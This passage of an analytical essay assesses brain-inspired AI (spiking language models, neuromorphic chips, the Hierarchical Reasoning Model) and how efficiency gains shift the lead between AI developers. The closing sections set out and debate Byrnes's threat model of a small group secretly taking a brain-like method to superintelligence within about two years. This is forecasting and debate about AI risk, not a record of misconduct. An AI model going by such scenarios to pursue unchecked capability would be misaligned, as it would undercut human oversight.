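| SpikingBrain-7B | MMLU | 65.8 | 74.2 |
| SpikingBrain-76B | MMLU | 73.6 | 75.3 |
| SpikingBrain2.0-5B | MMLU | 69.1 | 72.5 |
| SpikingBrain2.0-5B | MATH | 52.3 | 72.3 |
| SpikingBrain2.0-5B, reasoning version | AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 76.7 |
| SpikingBrain2.0-5B, reasoning version | AIME 2025 | 43.3 | 73.3 |

Conversion preserved most of the general knowledge but much less of the ability to solve hard problems. Pan and colleagues attribute the AIME gap mainly to a shortage of equally hard training examples. This is plausible, since further training with a stronger Qwen model as the teacher raised the 2024 score from 33.3 to 46.7. SpikingBrain's scores in the first two rows are also slightly inflated, because they come from versions that still used ordinary numbers. Switching to spikes and 8-bit weights lowered the average score by another one to two points.

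SpikingBrain's best-known result is that it starts answering a four-million-token prompt more than 100 times faster than Qwen2.5. The researchers extrapolated that figure from shorter prompts, and the speedup they measured at one million tokens was 26.5-fold. The speedup comes from a form of attention that needs less computation, which many non-spiking models also use. The 2026 report simulated a chip that used a little over half the power of a comparable 8-bit design and took up 70.6% less area. The energy saving would be useful, but it is far smaller than the 97.7% in the first report.

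The researchers trained the first models on hundreds of graphics chips from MetaX, a Chinese company. The chips reached 23.4% of their theoretical speed, close to the 25.8% the researchers measured on Nvidia's A800. This is good evidence that Chinese chips can train large models, but it has little to do with spikes.

Other spiking language models of 2026 are smaller still. *BiSpikCLM* (2026) describes one with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 25 billion tokens with a conventional model as its teacher. The largest model in *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) has a billion parameters and was trained on half a billion tokens.

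### What the chips have run

Of the brain-inspired chips, IBM's NorthPole has the strongest results with ordinary language models. Its design resembles the brain in that all of its memory sits on the chip, spread among 256 small processors, but it does not use spikes. *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) reports that 16 NorthPole cards running a transformer with 3 billion parameters together produced 28,356 tokens a second and drew 672 watts.

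IBM reports that NorthPole produced 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as an Nvidia H100, but the H100 was handling one request at a time to answer as quickly as possible, which is very inefficient. Nvidia's low-power L4 chip, handling 64 requests at once, came within a factor of 2.2 of NorthPole's efficiency, though each user waited 47 times longer for each token. NorthPole also benefited from using 4-bit numbers throughout, while the Nvidia chips used 4-bit weights but 16-bit numbers for the signals between units.

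IBM made NorthPole with a 12-nanometre process, several generations older than those used for Nvidia's L4 and H100. eeNews Europe reported that NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule as graphics chips made with similar technology on an earlier image-recognition test. A good design can evidently make up for older manufacturing technology, which matters to any country that cannot buy the newest chipmaking equipment.

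However, keeping all the memory on the chip limits the size of the model. NorthPole's processors have only 192 megabytes of it in total. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole and colleagues (2025) needed a rack of 288 cards, drawing 30 kilowatts, to run three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model. The weights alone of a trillion-parameter model would take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, filling about 2,600 cards, or nine such racks.

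Intel's Loihi 2 works more like the brain because its units can communicate by spikes. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a language model with 370 million parameters for it. The paper estimates that the chips would produce 41.5 tokens a second at 0.4 joules per token. Transformers of similar size on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras, produced about 15 tokens a second at 0.7 joules or more per token.

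The Loihi figures come from a preliminary version that was not fully optimised. The model is also weak. It averaged 39.6% on six tests, compared with 51.1% for a Qwen model with 500 million parameters, though Abreu and colleagues expect better training to close much of the gap. The advantage also depends on the task. When the model read a 16,000-token text, an H100 used about a quarter as much energy per token as Loihi 2.

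Hala Point, which Intel (2024) called the world's largest neuromorphic system, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a box the size of a microwave oven. It has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel reported an efficiency of 15 trillion operations a second per watt and said this rivals or exceeds the efficiency of graphics chips. The test fed random noise to a network with nine-tenths of its connections removed and a tenth of its units active. It measured how fast the hardware can calculate under favourable conditions, but did not measure how well Hala Point would do a useful task.

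Zhejiang University's *World's first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025) announced a machine with more neurons, the Darwin Monkey, which has over two billion across 960 chips. It draws about 2,000 watts, which Live Science compared to an electric kettle. The university said that the machine runs a brain-inspired DeepSeek model that can reason and solve mathematical problems. It gave no scores for these tasks, and the neuron count measures only the machine's size.

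Researchers at Peking University built a chip up to 478 times faster than Nvidia's A100 at cortical surface reconstruction, which means creating a three-dimensional model of the brain's folded surface for use in medicine. According to Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026), the chip stores data and solves the necessary equations in the same material.

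Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, reports that the Peking University chip was 50 to 478 times faster than Nvidia's A100. The A100 is a general-purpose chip from 2020, so a specialised chip should beat it at its own speciality. Against other specialised chips, the Peking University design was 4 to 36 times faster at related calculations. That is still impressive and may benefit surgeons, but the researchers did not test a language model, and the result does not imply that the chip could run one 478 times faster.

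### Testing the brain-styled part

In June 2025 Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with only 27 million parameters. Its design is based on the idea that the brain works at several speeds. A slow module plans, a fast module works out the details, and the two take turns. Sapient reported that HRM scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. The model had trained on about 1,000 puzzles.

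ARC Prize, which runs the test, checked the result on puzzles that are not available online. Its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, says HRM scored 32%, which ARC Prize considered impressive for such a small model. HRM scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

The testers then changed one part of the system at a time to find out what was responsible for HRM's score. When they replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, it scored within about five points of HRM without special tuning. HRM also used more compute than the transformer, which may explain some of the difference.

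A loop around the modules improved HRM's score far more. After each pass, HRM either stops or feeds its answer back in to refine it. One round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and the score doubled between one pass and eight. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training.

Later work supports this. ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025 to the Tiny Recursive Model, a single network with about 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer. It has no separate slow and fast modules, yet it scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) also treats HRM's split into two modules as unnecessary for its performance.

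Researchers had already put a feedback loop like HRM's around a transformer, in a design called the Universal Transformer, without needing HRM's theory of fast and slow thinking. The brain also has many feedback loops, so HRM's defenders could argue that the part that worked is still brain-like. The theory may have helped Sapient find a good system, but it explained poorly why the system worked. Few builders of brain-inspired systems have published a comparison this careful, and without one, a good score is weak evidence that the biological idea helped.

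### How far brain emulation has got

Researchers have made more progress in mapping brains than in emulating them. In 2024 the international FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons. Researchers used the map to build a simulation with simple integrate-and-fire neurons, and the simulation correctly predicted some of the neurons that make a fly feed when it tastes sugar. The simulation did not learn, and the researchers had to estimate the strength of each connection from the number of synapses.

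Maps of mammal brains are far less complete. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, and a human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample. Zhejiang University says its Darwin Monkey machine can simulate the brains of mice and macaques at various scales. But a machine can simulate as many neurons as a macaque has without copying a real macaque's connections, which nobody has fully mapped. Brain emulation is therefore very unlikely to affect the AI race before other approaches do.

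### Learning from less data, and after release

Liu's experiment is also a small test of whether brain-like AI can learn from less data, because the spiking model and GPT-2 were trained on the same 3 billion tokens. If spikes made learning more efficient, the spiking model should have predicted text better, but it did slightly worse.

HRM's 1,000 training puzzles included the worked examples from the puzzles it would later have to solve, so it is a weaker example of learning from little data than it first appears. Trained on those worked examples alone, it still scored 31%. HRM also identifies each puzzle by a label and cannot attempt one whose label was absent from its training. CompressARC, another small program, does not try to imitate the brain, yet it scored between 20% and 34% after training only on the puzzle it was trying to solve.

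There is even less evidence on continual learning. Intel hoped in 2024 that research with Hala Point would lead to LLMs that learn continuously from new data, which could save the energy now spent on retraining. The Darwin Monkey's chips can also adjust their connections while running. Neither announcement included a test of whether a language model could learn something new this way and keep what it already knew. The extra training badly damaged SpikingBrain2.0's ability to follow instructions, a common problem when models are trained further, and the researchers had to restore that ability with another round of training.

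These results are weak evidence about Byrnes's proposal, because the language models and puzzle solvers all learned through gradients, as ordinary networks do, rather than through a new method. The results suggest that copying the brain's spikes or layout is not enough to match its learning efficiency, which Byrnes could readily accept.

### Running a model and training one

No brain-inspired system has matched the leading LLMs on general tasks. The best SpikingBrain model scored about as well on general knowledge as open models from 2023 and 2024, and slightly below the small Qwen model it was built from. NorthPole can run a conventional LLM with almost no loss of accuracy, but the LLM's abilities don't come from the chip.

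All the measured savings come from running models, not training them. NorthPole and Loihi 2 ran conventionally trained language models, and SpikingBrain was trained on graphics chips. In the one careful comparison of training, a spiking model needed more than ten times as much compute as a transformer. A neuromorphic chip might do each operation more efficiently, but nobody has trained a competitive language model on one.

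Using less energy to run models would still be valuable. Appuswamy and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum estimate that running models accounts for about 80% of AI's environmental footprint and training for 20%. If energy use splits the same way, chips that run models 2.2 times as efficiently as today's would cut the total by over 40%. A company short of electricity could use the saved power to serve more customers or train models.

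Such chips might also make part of training cheaper. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at each problem. Efficient chips could generate these attempts while graphics chips updated the model's weights. But the efficient chips would have to reload the weights after each update, and NorthPole is designed to keep the same weights in place.

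## Whether a more efficient method helps leaders or followers

A brain-inspired method that reduced the computing power needed for training could help followers, who are short of chips, but leaders could use it too and would have more chips to use it on. Who gains more depends on how the method's advantage changes with scale and on whether extra computing power still improves the result.

### Access and performance

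*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of efficiency gains. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so every developer's best model improves, including the leader's.

They describe training as a process in which hardware turns money into arithmetic operations and algorithms turn those operations into performance. A cheaper neuromorphic chip would supply more operations for the same money, while a brain-like learning method would get more performance from each operation. Either would produce both effects.

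The access effect can be very large. Pilz and colleagues cite a fall in the cost of training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) describes a similar fall for the language model GPT-2, which OpenAI spent about $43,000 training in 2019 and which a program called nanochat now matches for $73. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better training data, and 12.5 from better algorithms and software tuning.

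But matching GPT-2 does not put anyone near the front of the race, because the leaders used similar savings to build much better models. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three developers with fixed budgets: a frontier company, a smaller firm and an individual. At first, none of them can afford to train a model with a new capability. One round of efficiency gains brings it within the frontier company's budget, a second within the smaller firm's, and a third within the individual's. By then the frontier company has benefited from two more rounds of gains since it could first train the model, and may have capabilities that nobody else can afford.

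In this example, greater efficiency lets more developers reach each capability without changing which developers are ahead. That result depends on the strong assumptions that everyone gets each improvement at the same time and that better performance is always worth having. A new paradigm could break either assumption. It could also give large developers a bigger efficiency gain than small ones, which seems to have happened the last time language models changed their basic design.

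### How much the transformer was worth

Researchers measure the value of a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training compute the old method needs to match the new one. If the old method needs 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to match a model that the new method trains with 10¹⁵ FLOP, the gain is 6. The gain may differ for a larger model, so one number is not always enough to describe a method.

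In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues set out to explain an earlier estimate that language-model algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They began with ablations, in which they put older parts back into a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

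Most of the parts made little difference. A newer activation function, the rule that sets each unit's output, gave a 1.17-fold gain, and newer schedules for adjusting the size of the training steps gave less than 1.05-fold. The largest gains were just under twofold. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced four parts at once, they measured a combined gain of only 1.33-fold, although the separate results implied 3.43-fold. The older parts probably work better with one another than with modern ones.

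They then trained models of many sizes, using both transformers and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the leading design for language before the transformer appeared in 2017. The transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28-fold at 10¹⁷, according to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), an analysis of the results by Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI. At the compute used to train the first transformers, the extrapolated gain is about 91-fold.

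The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, since its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Most of the apparent progress in efficiency comes from using this one invention at ever larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the training compute of 2023 and estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. They credit the switch to transformers with a factor of about 350, a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data with a factor of about 4, and all other changes together with a factor of less than 3.

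Small developers gained much less. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that, for a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips. In Forethought's comparison for 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for developers who kept pace with the frontier, but only 155-fold for a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The difference also matters for rules that limit the size of training runs.

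These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and those with LSTMs stayed below 10¹⁷, as Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two designs' rates of improvement a quarter larger or smaller, their total changed from 3,360 to as much as 35,860 or as little as 485. The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, but weak evidence about its size in today's largest models.

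### Two rivals with a tenfold gap

A tenfold difference in compute is realistic. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Suppose a follower trains a model with 10¹⁶ FLOP and a leader trains one with 10¹⁷. Both start with an old method, then one or both adopt a new one. Effective compute is the compute the old method would need to match each model, so it equals actual compute multiplied by the new method's efficiency gain.

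If the gain is the same at every scale, the new method multiplies both rivals' effective compute equally and the leader stays ten times ahead. The transformer's gain was not constant. It rose from 6 to 28 while compute rose 100-fold, which implies

gain ∝ compute^0.33

effective compute ∝ compute × compute^0.33 = compute^1.33

At this rate, the method multiplies the follower's effective compute by 13 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and the leader's by 28 at 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a tenfold gap in compute becomes a gap of about 21 times (10^1.33) in effective compute.

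| Who has the new method | Follower's effective compute | Leader's effective compute | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ | Leader ahead 10-fold |
| Both, with a constant gain of 13 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | Leader ahead 10-fold |
| Both, with a gain that grows | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | Leader ahead 21-fold |
| Only the leader | 10¹⁶ | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | Leader ahead 280-fold |
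| Only the follower | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ | Follower ahead 1.3-fold |

The figure of 21 is approximate. Ho puts the transformer's gain at 26 for a run of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which would imply a gap of about 26.

A 21-fold gap also overstates the follower's disadvantage, because it is measured in the compute of a method that both rivals have abandoned. With the new method, the follower still needs ten times its current compute to match the leader's model, but the difference in quality between their models grows. Language is partly unpredictable, so no model can reduce its loss to zero, but more compute removes some of the avoidable part. In the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, ten times as much compute removes about 14% of the avoidable loss for an LSTM and 19% for a transformer. A scale-dependent method therefore makes the leader's extra chips more valuable, though not overwhelmingly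 so.

Whether both rivals have the method matters far more. If the leader keeps it secret, its advantage grows from 10-fold to 280-fold. If the follower keeps it secret, the follower moves slightly ahead despite having a tenth of the compute. A follower can overtake by keeping the method secret only if the method's gain at the follower's scale is larger than the follower's disadvantage in compute.

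Pilz and colleagues expect improvements to reach developers unequally, because large companies employ more researchers and increasingly keep their findings private. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and data in 2019, but almost none about GPT-4's in 2023. Some large companies also design their own chips, which they can use earlier and more cheaply than their customers.

### Other gains that depend on scale

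Forethought points to mixture-of-experts models as another likely example, so the transformer may not be a special case. These models divide part of their network into many sections and use only a few for each token, which saves computation. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that this doubles efficiency at any scale. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, one sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both studies found that the gain grows with compute, but they disagree about its size, since the larger gain comes from the smaller run.

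Reinforcement learning probably also works better at scale. A model too weak to solve any of its practice problems has no successes to learn from. Forethought thinks the gain from reinforcement learning probably grows with scale, but says that nobody has measured this cleanly. Developers combine reinforcement learning with several other stages of training, which makes its contribution hard to isolate.

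Some improvements instead help less as scale increases. Forethought cites research in which filtering out poor training data helped small runs but became harmful with enough compute. Such an improvement would favour followers. Greater efficiency doesn't necessarily widen the gap between leaders and followers, so researchers would have to test a brain-inspired method at several scales to learn whom it helps.

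Saunders and colleagues found that spiking language models had a disadvantage that shrank as compute increased. If it ever became an advantage in much larger runs, only developers with enough compute for those runs would benefit, and followers would be better off with conventional models.

### A threshold within both rivals' reach

The pattern would be very different if brain-like AGI needed as little training compute as Byrnes expects. A developer would then need a fixed minimum amount of compute, and might gain little from training with more.

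If a lifetime of human-like learning took 10²⁴ FLOP, a leader with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute used to train Grok 4, would have 500 times what it needed. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have 50 times what it needed. If the extra compute added nothing, both would train equally capable systems despite the tenfold gap.

A fixed compute threshold for AGI closes the gap between leader and follower immediately only if the follower already has enough compute to reach it. If AGI needed 10²⁶ FLOP, only the leader would have enough. If it needed 10²⁸, as in Cotra's lifetime-based estimate, the leader would need 20 times its current compute and the follower 200 times. With compute growing fivefold a year for both, the leader would reach that level in about 22 months and the follower in 39.

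For followers to catch up, extra compute must also stop being useful once they pass the threshold, which is a separate assumption. Pilz and colleagues call this point a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving little to gain since then. A content filter that already catches most harmful phrases also gains little from a better language model. As leaders approach a ceiling, cheaper training lets everyone else catch up.

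Human-level ability is less clearly a limit. A system that learned like a person might become much more capable with a larger network or more experience. Forethought notes that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do calculations that no other primate can. This is some evidence that a brain-like method would keep improving with scale, but it comes from one lineage and does not show whether the gains continue beyond the size of the human brain.

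Even a small difference in quality can matter in direct competition. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of financial trading, where a slightly faster program can take most of the profit, and legal disputes, where one side has to lose. Cyberattack and defence may work similarly. Early leaders can also keep their customers after losing their technical advantage, for instance by building their models into products that people already use. A follower that reaches the same threshold a year later may therefore be in a much weaker position, even if its system is equally good.

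### How quickly followers catch up today

Forecasters have tried to measure the access effect directly by estimating how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Of two studies that Ho co-wrote, the first put the rate at 3-fold a year for models from 2012 to 2023, counting only the initial training on text, and the later one put it at 6-fold. The highest headline figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation.

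The last column below converts each estimate into a delay, assuming that a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute gets no additional compute and catches up only through better methods and data.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Plausible range | Time to match the leader's current model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho's 2024 study | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 25 months |
| Ho's 2025 study | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 15 months |
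| Ho's overall guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | | 10 months |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 9 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | | 7 months |

The 60-fold figure is MIRI's weighted average of yearly rates for several scores on an index of AI ability. For each score, MIRI found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, drew a line through them, and calculated the yearly rate from the line's slope.

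Ho objects that each line is based on only a few models, so one unusual model can produce an absurd result. For instance, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that reduction every month for a year would reduce the compute needed more than 200-million-fold. One score in MIRI's analysis gave a rate of 30,000-fold a year. Without it, the weighted average would fall from about 60-fold to about 25-fold.

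Another critic suspected that two wastefully trained models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, had inflated the result by making later models look efficient. Removing both lowered the average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold. The median is the better summary of MIRI's data, and it is not far from Ho's 10-fold guess. Both figures may somewhat overstate the drop in training compute needed for a given capability, because developers tune newer models to popular tests and because newer models do more computation while answering, which estimates of training compute leave out.

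Much of this catching up depends on the leaders having gone first, particularly when followers use distillation. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT language model with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation lets followers match the teacher model with less compute, but not surpass it, so it has an access effect with almost no performance effect.

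Followers usually increase their compute as well. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year while a follower's own compute grows fivefold, the follower makes up a tenfold gap in about seven months. That is close to the six months by which Chinese developers seem to trail American ones. The match may be partly luck, because the inputs are so uncertain, but it suggests that a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute need not be several years behind.

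A brain-like method could make catching up faster or slower. A system that learned mainly from its own experience might give followers less to copy than an LLM, whose written answers make good training data. But if training were as cheap as Byrnes expects, followers who knew the method would have little need to distill the leader's model. Researchers also disagree about how many small improvements would remain to be found after the main discovery, each of which the leader could keep private.

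### What the leader's extra chips would do

If a brain-like system needed little compute to train, nearly all of a developer's chips would be free to run copies of it. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to match the brain, running one copy at human speed would take about 2.5 H100s. Even if both had the same system, a leader with Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100s could run 600,000 copies, while a follower with a tenth of the chips could run 60,000.

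The size of this advantage depends on what extra copies can accomplish. Customers' questions are easy to divide among copies, so ten times as many copies can serve ten times as many people. Research is harder to divide, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones and someone has to combine the findings. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, who argues that these limits could hold back progress even with millions of automated researchers. If research output grew only with the square root of the number of copies, ten times as many copies would give the leader about 3.2 times as much research.

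Pilz and colleagues also suggest that large developers near a performance ceiling could still defend against misuse by running more copies of their models, or running them faster. They point out that a leader could assign automated workers to improve its algorithms and hardware. A leader with slightly more copies than its rival could then build a better successor, even if both began with the same system.

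How many copies a developer can run depends on more than how many chips it has. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. More efficient neuromorphic chips could add to this growth, particularly where electricity is scarce. If every developer could buy them, the leader would still run ten times as many copies as a follower. A follower would narrow the gap only if it got the chips first or if a power shortage had held it back more than the leader.

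A large stock of chips could be more valuable if brain-like systems need a lot of memory. At one byte per synapse, each copy would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s, so the leader could run only 1,200 copies and the follower 120. If each copy needed only 10 to 100 gigabytes, as Byrnes estimates, memory would limit both far less.

With continual learning, copies of a brain-like system could each learn something different at work, whereas copies of today's LLMs mostly share one fixed set of parameters. If developers could combine what the copies had learned, the leader's system would gain ten times as much experience each day as its rival's, and its lead in quality could grow even though both had passed the same training threshold. If developers could not combine the knowledge, each copy would have to learn from its own experience, as people do, and the leader would have more specialists but not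 necessarily better ones.

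## Who would find a new paradigm, and how fast a lead could open

A better method can outweigh a tenfold gap in computing power if only one developer has it. The size of that developer's lead then depends on who finds the method and how soon others learn it. Byrnes makes the boldest prediction about both in *Foom & Doom 1*, where he expects a small group to take a brain-like method from obscurity to superintelligence within about two years. Superintelligence here means AI that can work things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field.

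### Thirty person-years

Byrnes doesn't think the method will be easy to find. He expects it to still look irrelevant to AGI just before it does anything impressive that LLMs cannot. From that point, he guesses that developers will need 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. By his reading, the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence.

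His main reason is that the two kinds of system learn differently. LLMs imitate human writing, which makes them useful early but, in Byrnes's view, leaves them struggling to go beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch. Any limitation that kept it from superintelligence, such as an inability to use language or to plan, would also keep it from being useful at all. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took little more.

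Developers could also improve on a human mind in ways that evolution could not. They could add neurons, run the system faster, make it more curious about ideas than about gossip, copy it, and merge what the copies learn. If they got stuck, they could consult the literature on the details of the brain, which Byrnes estimates at 100,000 papers. Those papers would make much more sense once someone understood how the brain works in outline.

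Byrnes expects training to take perhaps two weeks on something like ten H100s. He thinks one gaming card might be enough, but doubts that researchers would limit themselves to one. He assumes the system would learn at least 100 times as fast as a person. At 100 times, a 20-year upbringing would take about ten weeks. Training in two weeks would require a speed-up of about 500 times. Developers could make several attempts a year at either speed. Byrnes's range starts at zero because he allows that a system might go from irrelevant to superintelligent within a week, during a single training run.

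He also doubts that the developers would sell early versions. They would not need the revenue to buy more chips, and their engineers could spend the time improving the system. Rivals who watch for new products and benchmark scores might therefore see nothing until very late.

### Effort divided by difficulty

Byrnes explains the speed of this takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest usefulness to far beyond human ability, with a relation from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

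rate of improvement in intelligence = effort spent on improving it ÷ difficulty of improving it

Bostrom calls the effort put into improving AI "optimization power" and the difficulty of improving it "recalcitrance". Most people who expect a fast takeoff from LLMs think the difficulty is high and rising, but that AI systems will take over the research and increase the effort even faster. Byrnes expects the difficulty to be so low that ordinary human effort is enough. Fifteen people can do 30 person-years of work in two years. Doing a million person-years in the same time would take 500,000 researchers, more than any company could hire, so a company would have to automate the work.

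Self-improving AI could still speed up development, but Byrnes argues that it would shorten only the last stage, because a brain-like system good enough to do excellent AI research would already be good at nearly everything else.

But low difficulty would help the second developer as much as the first. If 30 person-years is enough, 300 researchers could in principle finish in five weeks. Research never divides that neatly, and the training runs alone would take weeks, but a large company that knew the idea might catch up within months. On Byrnes's own assumptions, then, the discoverer's lead would end soon after others learned the idea.

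### Would someone have found it already?

The oldest objection, which Byrnes associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is that a far better method would be worth a fortune, so someone would probably have found it already. People also tend to start using profitable technologies while they still work badly. In Christiano's picture of a gradual takeoff, world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, so everyone would notice AI transforming the economy well before superintelligence.

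Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake. His counterexamples are wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. The first three don't support his case much because nobody was spending billions of dollars looking for them. The chain reaction is a closer parallel because it depended on advances in physics, and a breakthrough in AI may depend on a similar advance in the theory of learning.

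A comment on Byrnes's post gives a better reason small groups might have missed the method. It puts a human lifetime of computation at roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. Few university groups could have afforded many experiments of that size before now. Large companies could, but they have concentrated on LLMs.

Christiano's other point, which is harder to answer, is that developers could use speed, copying and size early on to make up for a system's weaknesses. Byrnes lists these advantages as ways to push a human-level system far beyond people, but a system with the judgement of a mediocre engineer would already be worth selling if it worked 100 times as fast. Byrnes replies that a gradual takeoff needs a bottleneck that keeps a system short of superintelligence for years but still lets it be useful, and he cannot think of one.

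### Greenblatt's case for a slower climb

In the comments under *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, suggests the inefficiency of the method itself as a candidate. The first version might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, while already beating them at some tasks. At 10²⁴ FLOP per lifetime, that is 10²⁷ FLOP, twice what was used to train Grok 4. Only a few companies could pay for it. Greenblatt expects one of them to automate large parts of AI research on a huge cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

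Greenblatt also doesn't accept that a simple idea leads quickly to a good program. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet researchers took many years to get from the early versions to the current ones.

Greenblatt also reads the history of Go differently. Programs took many years to pass through the range of human players, and some did quite well by imitating people. Greenblatt estimates that, for programs like AlphaZero, each tenfold increase in compute added two to four standard deviations of human skill. Going from a skilled player to one far better than any human would then take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, Greenblatt expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same gain would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

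How long that climb would take depends on how much compute the first version needs. A developer whose system reached a skilled human level with 10²⁴ FLOP could multiply its compute by 300 almost at once, because the larger run would still use less compute than the Grok 4 run. A developer who needed 10²⁷ FLOP to reach that level would have to wait about three and a half years for a 300-fold increase, if compute kept growing fivefold a year. Better algorithms would shorten the wait. The first version's efficiency therefore affects how sudden the takeoff is and who can take part, but nobody can measure that efficiency yet.

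Developers might also smooth the transition by combining a brain-like method with LLMs, or by training it to imitate people far more than human children do. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way. If Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks what he means, and a reflex to repeat it would not help her learn. Greenblatt answers that people do learn from imitation, and that developers would only need to find some use for the data. Developers have already combined brain-inspired features with LLMs. SpikingBrain, for example, builds on Alibaba's Qwen. A hybrid is therefore quite plausible, and would favour companies that already have a strong LLM.

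Another commenter points out that evolution works by small steps, each of which had to be useful. If the brain's method consists of, say, 20 innovations, developers might find a few, build something moderately capable, and then need years to find the rest. Byrnes replies that a partial copy would not do anything that LLMs cannot already do. A rat's brain is useful to a rat, but no company would pay for programming help from an AI with a rat's abilities. As LLMs improve, a partial copy has to be more capable to impress anyone, so progress is more likely to stay hidden.

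Greenblatt is probably right that the first useful version will be inefficient and that large companies will be able to run it before small ones. But his argument is weaker if the method starts out even roughly as efficient as the brain, because today's leading companies already have hundreds of times the computing power it would need.

### The nanochat test

The disagreement is partly about how new methods mature. If they need thousands of small improvements, the developer with the most researchers should pull ahead. If researchers soon get close to the best results their data and hardware allow, a small team could do all the work alone. Byrnes leans towards the second view and tests it against the history of LLMs in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

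He quotes a 2018 claim by Christiano that goes further still. Christiano thought that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, software tools and data of 2017, could plausibly come close to the best AI of 2017 in three years, or 60 person-years of work. So Christiano, whose other arguments count against a sudden takeoff, agrees with Byrnes that a new method takes little work to mature. Unlike Byrnes, he makes no exception for paradigms that are hard to discover.

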